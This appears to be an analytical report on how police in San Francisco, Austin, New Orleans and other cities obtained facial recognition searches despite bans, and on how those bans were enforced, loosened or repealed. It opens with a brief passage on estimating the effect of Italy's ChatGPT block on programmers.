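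Programmers who had never used ChatGPT dilute the result in the same way. If half of them used it and 30 percent of those users kept access, only 35 in 100 programmers lost access. A measured fall of 6.4 percent would then mean a fall of about 18 percent among those 35.

Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that, because of circumvention, their results are a lower bound on the true effects. That is reasonable where they found a clear effect, such as the rise in accepted changes among newer users, but it doesn't help interpret their overall estimate for Italian programmers, which was close to zero. Dividing that estimate by 0.7 to adjust for circumvention leaves it close to zero, with a wider margin of error. It could mean that many programmers got around the block, or that they lost ChatGPT and managed without it.

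## What facial recognition bans forbid, and how police still obtained face searches

City bans on facial recognition apply to public employees, whose emails and reports outsiders can often request, so breaches are easier to document than VPN use was in Italy. After San Francisco and Austin banned the technology, some of their police officers asked other agencies to run face searches for them. A *third-party search* is one that another agency, a company or a private group runs for a police department.

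MacMillan (2024), who investigated these searches for The Washington Post, cites a count of 21 cities or counties and one state, Vermont, that had voted to prohibit police from using facial recognition. The wording of each law determines whether it also prohibits third-party searches.

### What the ordinances forbid

The simplest ban stops a police department from buying or running facial recognition software. Officers can still send a photo to a neighboring department that has the software, unless the law also forbids them from requesting a search or using the result.

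The San Francisco Administrative Code forbids city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" either facial recognition technology or information obtained from it. A department that receives such information unintentionally does not break the law if it did not request the information and logs the event in its annual surveillance report. Some such exception is hard to avoid, because a detective cannot know that an email contains a facial recognition match before opening it.

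The code applies to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". The police department has not taken the view that this wording excludes searches on another agency's computer, though a lawyer could argue that it does. In a report to the Board of Supervisors, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) said it had told all its members in January 2021 that the law covered information "from city or non-city entities", with very narrow exceptions.

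The wording that went to Berkeley City Council (2019) in October lists "request" among the forbidden acts, while San Francisco's code mentions requests only as a reason for losing the exception. A Berkeley officer therefore breaks the rule by asking for a search, even if it finds no match. A San Francisco officer who asks for a search and gets no match has arguably obtained no information.

Austin's ban, part of a June 2020 council resolution, also covers "information obtained" from facial recognition. The city manager can approve exceptions in cases of imminent threat or danger.

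### Cities that left a way round

Other cities wrote looser rules. Pittsburgh's ordinance doesn't cover databases or technology that other government bodies operate. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*, an early 2021 review of 17 bans, found six cities where officials said police could still receive facial recognition results from others.

| City | Results from other agencies | Results from businesses |
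|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Only if police did not ask for them | Only if police did not ask for them |
| San Francisco | Only if unrequested, unintentional and logged | Only if unrequested, unintentional and logged |
| Austin | Only in imminent danger, with the city manager's approval | Only in imminent danger, with the city manager's approval |
| Pittsburgh | Allowed | Not mentioned in the exemption |
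| Boston | Allowed, according to a city councilor's policy director | No official statement |
| Alameda, California | Allowed if the city does not directly seek the software, according to a city manager's deputy | No official statement |
| Madison, Wisconsin | Wording similar to Pittsburgh's | Allowed, according to police |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | Allowed, according to police | Forbidden, according to police |
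| Northampton, Massachusetts | Disputed | Disputed |

The six officials were describing what they thought the law allowed, which doesn't show that their police had done it. Pittsburgh council member Ricky Burgess, however, told colleagues in 2020 that the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania, and called the ban "window dressing". A police spokesperson told MacMillan that the department does not use the technology.

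In Northampton, the dispute is over whether the law has a gap at all. The police chief, Jody Kasper, told The Markup that the department could use facial recognition results from businesses and outside agencies. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), replied that the law forbids police to spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and contains no exceptions. If Marlow describes the law correctly, his reading is stronger, because an officer who follows up a match spends working time on it. But officers would follow Kasper's reading unless a court or the city council overruled it.

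Supporters of bans disagree about whether these gaps are mistakes. Kade Crockford of the ACLU's Massachusetts branch said that police may struggle to tell whether a tip came from facial recognition, and worried that they would ignore a rule that also covered information from outside agencies. Mohammad Tajsar, an ACLU lawyer in Southern California, expected police to use any exception they were given. Both worries are reasonable. Berkeley and San Francisco forbid police from requesting searches but tolerate unsolicited results, which addresses Crockford's concern fairly well because officers always know whether they have asked for a search.

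These differences make reporters more likely to find violations in cities with strict bans, even if police elsewhere obtain more searches. An Austin officer who emails a neighboring department for a face search breaks the city's rules, but a Pittsburgh officer who emails the same request to a state agency probably doesn't.

### Federal sites, county officers and private businesses

Under the San Francisco Administrative Code's definitions, the city's ban does not apply to federally regulated facilities at its airport or port. City ordinances also cannot bind federal agencies such as the FBI, which can run their own face searches in cities with bans.

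The district attorney and the sheriff are also largely outside San Francisco's law. Both are county officers, and California bars cities from interfering with their power to investigate or prosecute crime. They can exempt a technology by certifying in writing that the ordinance would obstruct their work. A 2025 San Francisco Controller's Office audit of how the city carries out the law, *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*, lists facial recognition software among its examples of exempt technologies at both offices. So a police detective and a prosecutor working on the same case may be under different rules.

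Most bans do not apply to businesses. The main exception is Portland, Oregon, whose second ordinance covers what the city calls "private entities in places of public accommodation", such as shops and restaurants. Businesses there may still use facial recognition when they need it to comply with federal, state or local law.

Portland's rule for businesses also limits the face recognition results its police can get from them. Without such a rule, a store could identify a suspected shoplifter with its own software and give the name to officers, who might never learn how the store got it. The Oregon Bankers Association asked the city for an exception so that banks could use the technology to give police evidence in robberies. The Portland Business Alliance wanted exceptions for airlines, hotels, retailers and others, and Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, which it had never lobbied before.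 Companies presumably lobbied because they expected the rule to have an effect.

### One search in San Francisco, from bulletin to match

In 2020, San Francisco police were looking for someone suspected of illegally firing a gun. They had a photo from a surveillance camera, which they put in a crime bulletin asking neighboring agencies for help.

The agencies that received the bulletin included the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), a fusion center, where federal, state and local agencies pool information about crime. Sergeant Michael Andraychak, a police spokesman, said NCRIC ran the photo through its facial recognition software, found a match in its database and sent it to San Francisco police (Techdirt, *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches Are Turning Good Evidence Into Illegally-Obtained*, 2020). Police arrested a man. He was awaiting trial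 in September 2020, when the San Francisco Chronicle reported the match and set off a dispute over whether police had broken the ban.

Andraychak said the department had not asked NCRIC for a face search. That is probably literally true, but NCRIC's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the center runs one whenever someone asks it to identify a person. A department that knows this can get a face search by sending a bulletin.

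San Francisco's police were well placed to know. Their chief, William Scott, chaired NCRIC's executive board, and two of their officers were assigned to the center, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that requested the department's records on the case.

City officials argued that the ban prevented police from using the match, even if they hadn't requested it. The department replied that several officers had recognized the suspect before the match arrived. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the department holds most of the evidence. Andraychak later told The Markup that from then on the department would not be able to use any identification made with facial recognition software.

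The San Francisco Police Department also seems not to have logged the match, although the law requires it to log even matches that nobody requested. Its website lists one report on facial recognition, the letter it sent the supervisors in February 2023. That letter describes the department's requests for searches and does not mention the gun case.

Chesa Boudin, then the city's district attorney, told MacMillan that the gun case was not unusual. He said police commonly sent "be on the lookout" flyers to other agencies, which might run the photos through their software and send back any matches. A police spokesman, Evan Sernoffsky, called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory" and denied that the practice was routine. Boudin had inside knowledge of the department's cases, but neither he nor Sernoffsky gave figures.

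### San Francisco's requests

In its February 2023 letter, the department admitted that two officers had explicitly asked for face searches. None produced a match.

| Date of request | Officer | Crime | Agency asked | Who investigated the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2020 | A | Robbery | A fusion center | Police internal affairs |
| 28 May 2020 | A | A robbery and an aggravated assault | A fusion center | Police internal affairs |
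| 17 June 2021 | B | Stabbing | A fusion center | Department of Police Accountability |
| 23 June 2021 | B | The same stabbing | Daly City police | Department of Police Accountability |

The department counted these as four requests. MacMillan counted at least five, presumably because the second email concerned two crimes. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports six without explaining the difference.

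Poor training may explain Officer A's requests. The department says the ban took effect on 15 July 2019, but it did not hold its first training on the law until September 2020, 14 months later, after Officer A had sent both emails. Officer B has less of an excuse, since the department had sent all members its written notice about facial recognition almost five months before that officer's first request.

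The face searches did not help solve the stabbing. The department had also circulated photos of the suspect to its own officers and other agencies, and a San Francisco officer recognized the person on 3 July 2021. Police then made an arrest.

### Austin's results

MacMillan found that between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin's police received the results of at least 13 face searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north. Leander had a contract with Clearview AI, whose software compares a photo with billions of images collected from social media and other websites.

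Austin officers explicitly asked for at least six of these searches. In the other seven or more, Leander supplied results, but the documents contain no clear request. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do* describes all 13 as requests, which overstates what the documents show. Austin's rule forbids using the results, whether or not officers asked for them, unless the city manager has approved an exception.

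Most of the searches went through one Leander officer, whose name Austin police shared with each other. In December 2022, an Austin detective wrote to him that the robbery unit had recommended him as someone "able to do facial recognition". Clearview forbids customers to share their access with other agencies, and in 2023 it said it would restrict a feature for exporting results. The officer appears to have avoided the export restriction by copying images into emails.

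Officers apparently thought some of the searches had found the right person. "That's him! Thank you very much," one replied after receiving an array of photos, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. Another search led police to suspect a 20-year-old of robbing a convenience store. He said he was innocent, while prosecutors pointed to a matching hand tattoo and a social media video in which he wore the same clothes as the robber. Both men were still awaiting trial when MacMillan's article appeared in May 2024.

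Austin's police department said that neither it nor the city had authorized the searches and that it would review them for violations. It does not appear to have published the outcome.

### Why the true numbers are unknown

The San Francisco and Austin figures are minimums. San Francisco's police department reported its own figures, which cover only requests it knew about and chose to classify as requests. They exclude the gun case and any other match that might have followed a bulletin.

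For Austin, MacMillan relied on public records requests and documents from confidential sources. These mostly concern emails with one neighboring department, Leander's. Detectives may also have asked Leander for searches by phone, leaving no written request, and another agency could have run searches that do not appear in those files.

Even a complete count would not show how much the bans reduced police use of facial recognition, because neither city has published comparable figures from before its ban. Austin's thirteen results in about 20 months come to roughly eight a year. That would be a 96 percent fall if its police had previously obtained 200 searches a year, but only a 20 percent fall if they had obtained ten.

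The hidden searches make the calculation even less certain. If the documents captured one search in ten, Austin would have received 80 a year, which is 60 percent fewer than 200 but eight times as many as ten.

Researchers would also need figures from similar cities without bans. Clearview and its competitors were winning police customers during these years, so police use in Austin might have grown considerably without a ban. In that case, a ban could have prevented many searches even if the number of searches stayed the same.

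San Francisco police stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, two years before the ban, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The ban may therefore have had little police use to reduce. If so, its main effect would have been to stop the department from buying a system later, and counting requests to other agencies is a poor way to measure that effect.

Some indirect evidence suggests that police used facial recognition less than they would have without the bans on buying and running software, but it doesn't show how much less. Austin's detectives would have had no reason to ask a suburban officer for favors if their own department had offered them Clearview. Having to find a willing contact and wait for a reply probably discouraged some searches, especially in minor cases.

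### How breaches come to light

Police rarely reveal a face search unless someone makes them. They usually treat a match as a lead, then look for other evidence to support an arrest, and prosecutors present that evidence in court instead of the match. The lawyers and judges MacMillan interviewed said that in most places prosecutors do not have to tell defendants that software identified them.

Police have also left face searches out of their reports in places where the technology is allowed. The Markup, citing an NBC investigation, says Miami officers used facial recognition to help arrest protesters but wrote in their reports only that they had used "investigative means". Defense lawyers learned about the searches from reporters. An officer who knows that a search was forbidden has even more reason to leave it out.

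Public records requests have uncovered more, but they are slow and depend on police cooperation. After the gun case, EFF asked San Francisco's police for 11 categories of documents, including their agreements with NCRIC. The department first released one statement it had already given to reporters. It produced 20 more pages, including the original bulletin, only after EFF complained to the Sunshine Ordinance Task Force, the city's appeals body for public records.

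EFF went before a committee of the task force in June 2021, and its complaint took a year and a half to reach a full hearing. The department said it could not find any agreement with NCRIC or any of the other missing records. The task force ruled unanimously that police had broken state and local records laws and gave them five days to answer the rest of the request. It voted to refer the department to the city's Ethics Commission for willful failure to comply, then withdrew the referral because it was unclear which official to name.

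San Francisco also requires city departments to report on their surveillance technology. Its officers' requests became public through this reporting, but only nearly three years after the first request. The police department filed two reports in December 2022, on license plate readers and gunshot detectors, and added the letter on facial recognition six weeks later. A department that never sends such a letter may face no questions, because nobody in the city government is responsible for checking.

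The Controller's Office made much the same criticism in October 2025. It found that no city body was responsible for monitoring whether departments complied with several parts of the law, and that the public learned of complaints only if departments reported them. The committee that helps departments write their surveillance policies had one full-time employee for this work. In San Jose, a privacy team of four full-time employees and one part-time employee checks records of who has used certain police systems.

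Even the audit was not designed to find secret face searches. The auditors mainly tested whether departments had followed the procedures for approving and reporting technology, using one technology from each department in their samples. Searching officers' emails for the names of known fusion centers and neighboring departments would be a more direct test.

News organizations have exposed several of the best-known cases. The Washington Post (2025), for example, reported that police in New Orleans had secretly monitored a private network of facial recognition cameras. Such reporting depends on finding a source or the right emails, so it cannot show how common these cases are.

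### What happens after a breach

The public does not know whether the San Francisco officers were disciplined. The police department investigated Officer A's requests, and the Department of Police Accountability, a separate city agency, investigated Officer B's. Sernoffsky accepted that the requests had violated the ordinance but declined to discuss discipline because it was a personnel matter.

The department faced no penalty from the city. In April 2023 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 9–0 to accept the department's surveillance report, along with those of 20 other city departments. The board's resolution, *Annual Surveillance Report Regarding Surveillance Technology* (2023), mentions the requests and states that police received no data and were improving their training. Brian Hofer, who heads Secure Justice, a group that monitors police surveillance, told MacMillan that the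 department was not taking the ban seriously and that stronger consequences were needed.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), as amended that December, lets people affected by a violation sue, but only after they send the city written notice and wait 30 days. If the city corrects the violation in that time, they cannot sue. Otherwise, they can ask a court to order the city to comply or to declare that it broke the law. The suit must be against the city, not the officer, and the clause does not provide for damages.

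This procedure works better for a continuing violation than for a past search. A department can stop using an unapproved camera within 30 days, but it cannot undo a search from two years earlier. It could retrain its officers and argue that this corrects the problem. The person may also never learn that police searched for their face, particularly if the search found no match.

Secure Justice sued San Francisco in July 2024. The suit alleges that police broke the facial recognition ban many times over four years, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024). Much of the suit concerns other parts of the surveillance law. For example, it alleges that police failed to submit 42 policies on existing equipment. Hofer, who helped draft the law, said the department had ignored every notice his group sent.

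The Controller's Office later confirmed part of the complaint about paperwork, finding that 22 police technologies already in use in 2019 still had no approved policy. That finding does not establish that police ran more face searches than they have admitted. The lawsuit was still under way in autumn 2025, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and there appears to have been no judgment since.

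Police would have a stronger reason to obey the ban if courts excluded evidence from unlawful searches, because a violation could then prevent a conviction. But San Francisco's enforcement clause does not provide for exclusion. Prosecutors also rarely present the match itself in court, so a judge would have to decide whether to also exclude evidence police found by following up on it. Boudin said he had been wary of prosecuting cases that might rest on information police obtained in violation of the ban, but another district attorney could have chosen to prosecute them.

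### San Francisco's law since 2019

San Francisco has kept its ban on facial recognition but has repeatedly loosened the law around it. Many ordinary devices come with facial recognition built in, such as phones that unlock when they recognize their owner. In December 2019, the city amended the law to let departments own these devices if they need them for other purposes, cannot delete the feature and do not use it.

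In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had proposed to give police more freedom. Police can now try a new surveillance technology for a year before they submit a policy to the supervisors, and can continue after that unless the supervisors reject it. The measure also exempted police drones and public safety cameras from the surveillance law.

The Controller's Office takes this to mean that police may use facial recognition on video from drones in vehicle pursuits. SFist, a local news site, reads the measure similarly. The ban on facial recognition is part of the law that no longer applies to exempt equipment, so the same argument might extend to fixed cameras, though the auditors do not draw that conclusion. There is no known case of San Francisco police using facial recognition on a drone. The city's Police Commission approved new drone rules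 on 14 October 2026, and some critics thought they did too little to protect privacy (Kafton, 2026, *New San Francisco police drone guidelines don't protect privacy enough, some say*).

The city has also made its checks on surveillance less frequent. In December 2024 the supervisors let departments report on their surveillance technology every two years instead of annually. Mission Local (2026) reported that in July 2026 they voted seven to four for a 362-page ordinance that, among other changes, cut the controller's surveillance audits from once a year to once every five years. The sponsor, Rafael Mandelman, said it would remove unnecessary requirements from the city's laws. Myrna Melgar, an opponent, agreed with the changes themselves but objected to combining so many in one vote.

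Lee Hepner, who helped write the 2019 law as an aide to its sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that between audits five years apart, departments could erase surveillance data and deadlines for legal action could pass. This is a serious objection for face searches, since Officer A's emails would have been four years old if auditors had first looked in 2024.

Another proposal would make it harder for residents to afford lawsuits under the surveillance law by ending the requirement that the city pay their legal fees if they win. Supervisor Matt Dorsey introduced the bill in September 2025, arguing that the requirement encouraged baseless suits and let the activists who wrote the law profit from it. The bill was still pending in mid-2026.

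EFF replied that most residents can't bring such a case without a lawyer, and that officials are often reluctant to expose their colleagues. EFF has a stake in this because it and the ACLU sued San Francisco in 2020 over police use of a business district's cameras. They lost the case and the appeal.

Dorsey's complaint about baseless suits is only partly convincing, because a plaintiff who loses collects no fees. The city still has to pay for its own defense, and it might face fewer suits if winners could not recover their costs. But that change would discourage strong cases as well as weak ones, and no official body in the city checks whether police comply with the ban.

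### Milwaukee's department ban

Milwaukee's police department imposed its ban on itself, which makes the ban harder for outsiders to enforce. San Francisco residents can go to court to enforce their city's ordinance, but enforcing an internal directive is normally up to the chief. However, a chief who has publicly given up a technology may be more willing to enforce a ban than one who never wanted the ban.

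The ban also came too late for people whom Milwaukee police had already identified with facial recognition. Defense attorneys and civil rights advocates told Blake that the cases still in court in September 2026 raise questions about accuracy and disclosure. A defendant can challenge a doubtful match only after learning of it, and the ban does not by itself require police or prosecutors to disclose past searches.

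## Why New Orleans and Virginia lifted their bans, and what followed

New Orleans and Virginia banned police facial recognition after officials discovered that officers had been using it, and both lifted their bans within two years. New Orleans then required its police to report each face search to the city council, so outsiders can compare the results with what supporters of the repeal promised. Those reports left out a second system, run by a private nonprofit, that sent officers live alerts for about two years.

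### From denial to a ban

For years, New Orleans officials told residents that the city did not use facial recognition. In mid-2020, an administrator of the city's camera center told a council hearing that "of course" the city did not use it in policing. That November, the ACLU of Louisiana asked for records on the subject, and the city replied that its police department "does not employ facial recognition software".

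The same month, the department admitted that state and federal agencies gave it access to the technology, according to The Lens' *New Orleans Police Department using facial recognition despite years of denial*. A police spokesman said that "employ", in the department's reply to the ACLU, might have meant "own". The ACLU of Louisiana then obtained nearly 50 pages of emails, the earliest from 2018, in which New Orleans police asked the state police's fusion center to identify faces. The center had a standard form for such requests. Yet Police Superintendent Shaun Ferguson told the council he had not known his department had access. The department had no policy on face searches and no figures on how often it requested them.

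The council learned of the searches partly by luck. An aide to Jason Williams, the council member sponsoring a new surveillance law, was checking that the law would not cause the police needless trouble when Ferguson mentioned the searches on a call.

Other agencies ran the facial recognition searches in New Orleans, so a ban on owning the software would have changed nothing. The law the council passed in December 2020 therefore also barred city officials from obtaining or using information derived from facial recognition. The Lens reported that they could still use such evidence if the city had neither requested it nor known that someone was producing it.

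An earlier draft required regular reports on the city's surveillance systems, but the council removed that requirement. As a result, nobody outside the police could easily check whether the searches stopped, and there appears to be no count of them from before the ban or from the 19 months it lasted.

### The arguments in 2022

The campaign for repeal grew out of a rise in killings. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) reported that homicides in New Orleans had risen 67 percent over two years compared with the previous two. *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban* (Myers) reported that the city had 145 murders in the first half of 2022, the most per resident of any US city. The city's police force had meanwhile shrunk to its smallest size in decades.

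The ban can't account for much of that rise. If Dave's two years were 2020 and 2021, the first was over before the ban took effect. But supporters of repeal mostly argued, more narrowly, that the ban was keeping a short-staffed department from solving particular crimes.

The Security Industry Association recounts two examples that Sergeant David Barnes gave the council. In one, detectives had a picture of a suspected serial rapist but identified him only much later, from DNA, after another abduction and rape. In the other, they could not identify a key witness to a shooting involving an officer.

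The rape case was a serious argument, because identifying the rapist early might have prevented a crime, but only if a search would have found him. Council member Lesli Harris asked Barnes how often the police had used facial recognition before the ban and with what results, and Barnes had no information on either. In the year after the repeal, 15 searches produced at most three correct matches. At that rate, a search for the rapist would have had about a one in five chance of identifying him, although a clear picture would have improved the odds.

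In May 2022 the privacy group EPIC (2022) and a coalition led by the campaign group Fight for the Future wrote to the council that the technology had no demonstrated effect on crime, and warned of racial bias. A federal study in 2019 had tested 189 programs and found that most misidentified Black and Asian people far more often than white people. The police cited newer federal tests, in which the most accurate programs showed almost no difference between groups. These findings are compatible, since the first describes the typical program of 2019 and the second describes the best ones available later. Neither shows how well a program works on a poor picture from a street camera.

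Harris and her colleague JP Morrell also wanted the law to bar police from ever using facial recognition to investigate consensual sex between adults or abortion, which Louisiana had just made a crime.

Businesses also pushed for repeal. The NOLA Coalition, a partnership of more than a hundred local companies and groups, made lifting the surveillance bans one of its first demands, according to Verite News. Williams, who had sponsored the ban and was by now the district attorney, told the council that facial recognition could be a "force multiplier" for the police.

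On 21 July 2022 the New Orleans council voted four to two to repeal the ban. Eugene Green, who had proposed the repeal, voted for it along with Freddie King, Oliver Thomas and Joe Giarrusso. Harris and Morrell voted against it. Helena Moreno, who also opposed repeal, was absent with Covid symptoms. Her vote would not have saved the ban, but the amendments on abortion and reporting failed without it.

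Two weeks later the council unanimously passed most of those amendments, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). That article gives the July vote as five to two, but this can't be right because only six members were there. The August law left out one proposed safeguard, which would have required a judge to approve each search. The city's criminal court judges had objected that they did not yet understand how the police would use the technology.

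The new rules let New Orleans police request facial recognition searches for listed violent crimes, but officers still could not run the software themselves. A detective had to exhaust other ways of identifying a suspect, get a supervisor's approval and send the picture to the state fusion center. Examiners there compared it with mugshots and other images, and at least two had to agree before the center returned a match.

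### What the searches produced

The first search under the new rules took place on 21 October 2022. Police wanted to identify a man suspected of a shooting, and the center replied that it could not match him because the photo was poor.

Two counts cover roughly the first year. AH Datalytics, a consultancy working for the council, compiled the earlier one, which Verite News published. The later one comes from Politico's *‘Wholly Ineffective and Pretty Obviously Racist’* (Ng, 2023), which is based on department logs obtained through public records requests. Federal monitors overseeing the department under a court agreement counted requests for calendar year 2023, and Government Technology's *New Orleans Considers Expanding Use of Facial Recognition Tech* gives their figures.

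| Count | Period | Requests | Searches run | Matches | Matches found to be wrong | Arrests of a matched person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AH Datalytics, in Verite News | 1 October 2022 to 1 July 2023 | 15 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Ng | October 2022 to September 2023 | 19 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Federal monitors, in Government Technology | January to December 2023 | 19 | Not given | One useful match | Not given | Not given |

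The first two counts overlap, so adding them would count most searches twice. They are consistent except in how they label one match. AH Datalytics called only two matches "bad", while Ng counts three as wrong, including one where police arrested someone else and noted that the matched man had not been in the area. Between July and September police ran two more searches, one of which apparently led to the first arrest. The remaining two matches were unconfirmed because those investigations were still open.

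The two figures of 19 requests match by coincidence, since they refer to different periods.

These numbers are too small to give a good estimate of accuracy. Three of the six matches were wrong, but with so few cases the long-run error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. The lack of arrests in the first nine months is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each search had a one in five chance of leading to an arrest, 13 searches would produce none about 5 percent of the time.

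The numbers are much better evidence of how little the police used the official procedure, because they cover every request the department reported. In a city with 145 murders in six months, police requested 19 searches in about a year. Fifteen searches could not have noticeably affected violent crime, even if they had all succeeded. The record therefore contradicts supporters' promise that the tool would help with a crime wave.

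The procedure is part of the explanation. According to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, investigators told the federal monitors they were reluctant to ask again because answers came slowly and earlier requests had rarely produced a match. Poor pictures probably mattered too. Bryan Lagarde, who runs the private network, says the city's cameras can capture faces clearly only up to about 25 feet away.

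In New Orleans, 40 percent of searches produced a match, a higher share than in New York in 2019, when police there reported 2,510 possible matches from 9,850 requests, or about 25 percent. New York did not disclose how many of its matches were wrong.

Rafael Goyeneche, who heads a local anti-crime group, told WWL in *Is NOPD’s use of facial recognition software a bust?* that the council had meant the technology as "a tool of last resort". He credited the rules with preventing false arrests. The logs partly support this, because in all three cases of a wrong match, detectives found other evidence and did not arrest the person the software had picked out. Green told Ng that the city would have won if the technology solved only one crime in ten years without abuse.

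Morrell called the results "wholly ineffective and pretty obviously racist". In Ng's count, 14 of the 15 searches were for Black suspects. New Orleans is a majority-Black city, and the logs don't record how many comparable cases with white suspects the police could have submitted, so the count alone doesn't show that officers chose cases by race. The department said that race played no part in its decisions.

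Opinions on the council barely changed. Morrell told Ng that he did not have the votes to bring back the ban, and a slim majority of members still supported the technology.

### Live alerts from Project NOLA

While the department was reporting about one or two face searches a month, some of its officers were using a faster system run by Project NOLA, a nonprofit that Lagarde, a former police officer, founded in 2009. It connects about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, hotels and churches to a control room on the University of New Orleans campus. About 200 of the cameras can recognize faces.

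The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) reports that Lagarde bought the first of these cameras in early 2023 with an $87,000 bequest. Lagarde has given the year as 2022 in some interviews. The cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist that Lagarde controls. When the software finds a match, it sends the person's name and location to an app that individual officers installed on their phones. The city had no contract with Project NOLA and paid it nothing.

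A theft case from 2024 shows how the police used the network:

1. A detective looking for someone who had snatched a cellphone sent Lagarde still pictures from the city's cameras.
2. Lagarde searched for the suspect's clothing in earlier Project NOLA video and found better images of his face.
3. Facial recognition suggested a name, which Lagarde gave to the detective.
4. The detective found photos of a man with that name on social media, saw that his tattoos matched and obtained an arrest warrant.
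5. Lagarde put the man on the watchlist. A few days later a camera recognized him in the French Quarter, and officers who received the alert arrested him.

The man pleaded guilty to theft. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not facial recognition. Barnes told the Post that the detective had asked only for video of the suspect, not for his location.

This was very different from the 2022 procedure. No state examiner checked the match, and the department did not include any Project NOLA case in its reports to the council. The 2022 law also prohibited facial recognition as a "surveillance tool", which is a fairly good description of cameras that scan everyone on a street.

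Defenders of the arrangement argued that the police were only receiving tips. Williams, the district attorney, compared Lagarde to a neighbor who looks out of her window and reports a crime. Lagarde thought officers were allowed to accept alerts but not to ask Project NOLA for help. The theft case is a problem for both views because the detective went to Lagarde first. An officer who installs an app to receive alerts has also, in effect, asked for all of them in advance.

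Project NOLA has claimed on Facebook that its facial recognition cameras played a role in at least 34 arrests. The official procedure had led to one arrest by May 2025, according to police records. The private system may plausibly have worked better, because its cameras are sharper and its alerts give officers a location as well as a name. But Lagarde chose which cases to publicize and, according to Barnes, sometimes overstated the technology's part in them. Nobody has published the number of false alerts. If the cameras scanned 10,000 faces a day and wrongly matched one in 10,000, they would have produced about 700 false alerts in two years, compared with at least 34 claimed arrests.

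At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges. The 2022 rules barred the police from requesting a face search for most nonviolent crimes.

Lagarde had been posting about his successes on Facebook since 2023, so the arrangement was less secret than it later seemed, but the public had no official record of it. The Post's reporters began requesting police records in February 2025 and compared incident reports and court files with his posts. In early April Anne Kirkpatrick, who had become superintendent in 2023, told Lagarde to turn off the alerts until she was sure they were legal. She said a captain had raised the problem during a review. The reporters' requests may also have influenced her decision, since the alerts had run for two years before anyone asked for the records.

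The 2022 reporting requirement had therefore failed to reveal the main use of facial recognition in the city. It relied on officers to report their own searches, and they evidently did not think they needed to report the alerts.

### The attempt to authorize live alerts

Within weeks of the Post's story, Green and Thomas proposed legalizing live facial recognition. Barnes, now a lieutenant, had written the draft. The Washington Post's *New Orleans pushes to legalize police use of ‘facial surveillance’* (2025) noted that no other US city had formally allowed police to track people this way. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reported that the draft covered missing persons and 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. It would have let the police either contract with Project NOLA or, as Kirkpatrick preferred, build their own system.

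Supporters could no longer argue that crime was rising, because New Orleans had 310 shootings in 2024, by far the fewest in the 14 years for which the council publishes figures. They pointed instead to the attack on New Year's Day 2025, when a man killed 14 people with a vehicle on Bourbon Street, and to the escape of ten inmates from the city's jail that May.

They could point to the jailbreak as a good example. Louisiana State Police sent Project NOLA the escapees' details, and Project NOLA says in Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* that the cameras found two of them in under ten minutes. State police arrested one. City officers could not receive the alerts at the time, but Kirkpatrick's pause did not bind state police or federal agencies, which kept using the network. Goyeneche thought city police should have the same technology as the state and federal officers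 working beside them. An opponent could conclude from the same case that the city could catch escapees without giving its own police live facial recognition.

The objection about immigration was the hardest to answer. The draft ordinance forbade using the data for immigration enforcement, but a new state law, Act 399, made it a felony for local officials to refuse certain requests from federal immigration agencies. Morrell said officials could go to jail under the state law for obeying the city's rule. Green replied that he trusted the police and the city's oversight, which does not address the legal problem, because a city ordinance cannot override a state criminal law.

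The council postponed the proposal several times, and Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew it in August 2025. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* quotes a campaign spokesperson who said the proposal needed "further study on impacts" and cited the new state law.

The 2022 rules therefore stayed in force, but the police probably did not fully obey them. Lagarde told reporters in December 2025 that Project NOLA still sent the department "unsolicited" tips when a camera spotted someone it was looking for, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). The pause had turned off the app's automatic alerts, but Project NOLA's staff could still pass on the same information by phone, text or email.

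In November 2025, seven months into the pause, officers were still sending photos to Lagarde so that his system could find suspects, according to emails obtained by the researcher Matthew Wollenweber. Stanley (2026) reported this for the ACLU in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*. Wollenweber filed a complaint, but the department dismissed it because, it said, sending a request was not a "use" of facial recognition. It had once relied on the word "employ" in a similar way.

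These emails are good evidence of third-party searches outside the official procedure, but weaker evidence that live alerts had resumed. Stanley cites a message of 5 November in which Lagarde told a detective he had "reactivated your account". A more ordinary explanation is that Lagarde meant the department's remote access to Project NOLA's cameras, which Project NOLA had cut off in September after homicide footage reached a television producer, and restored after a meeting with Kirkpatrick on 4 November. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported in December that the live face alerts were still off. Stanley argues that officers probably continued to use the system into 2026, but the police had released no emails from after November.

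Kirkpatrick had promised a review of how many officers used the alerts, how many arrests followed and how often the matches were wrong. The department does not appear to have published one.

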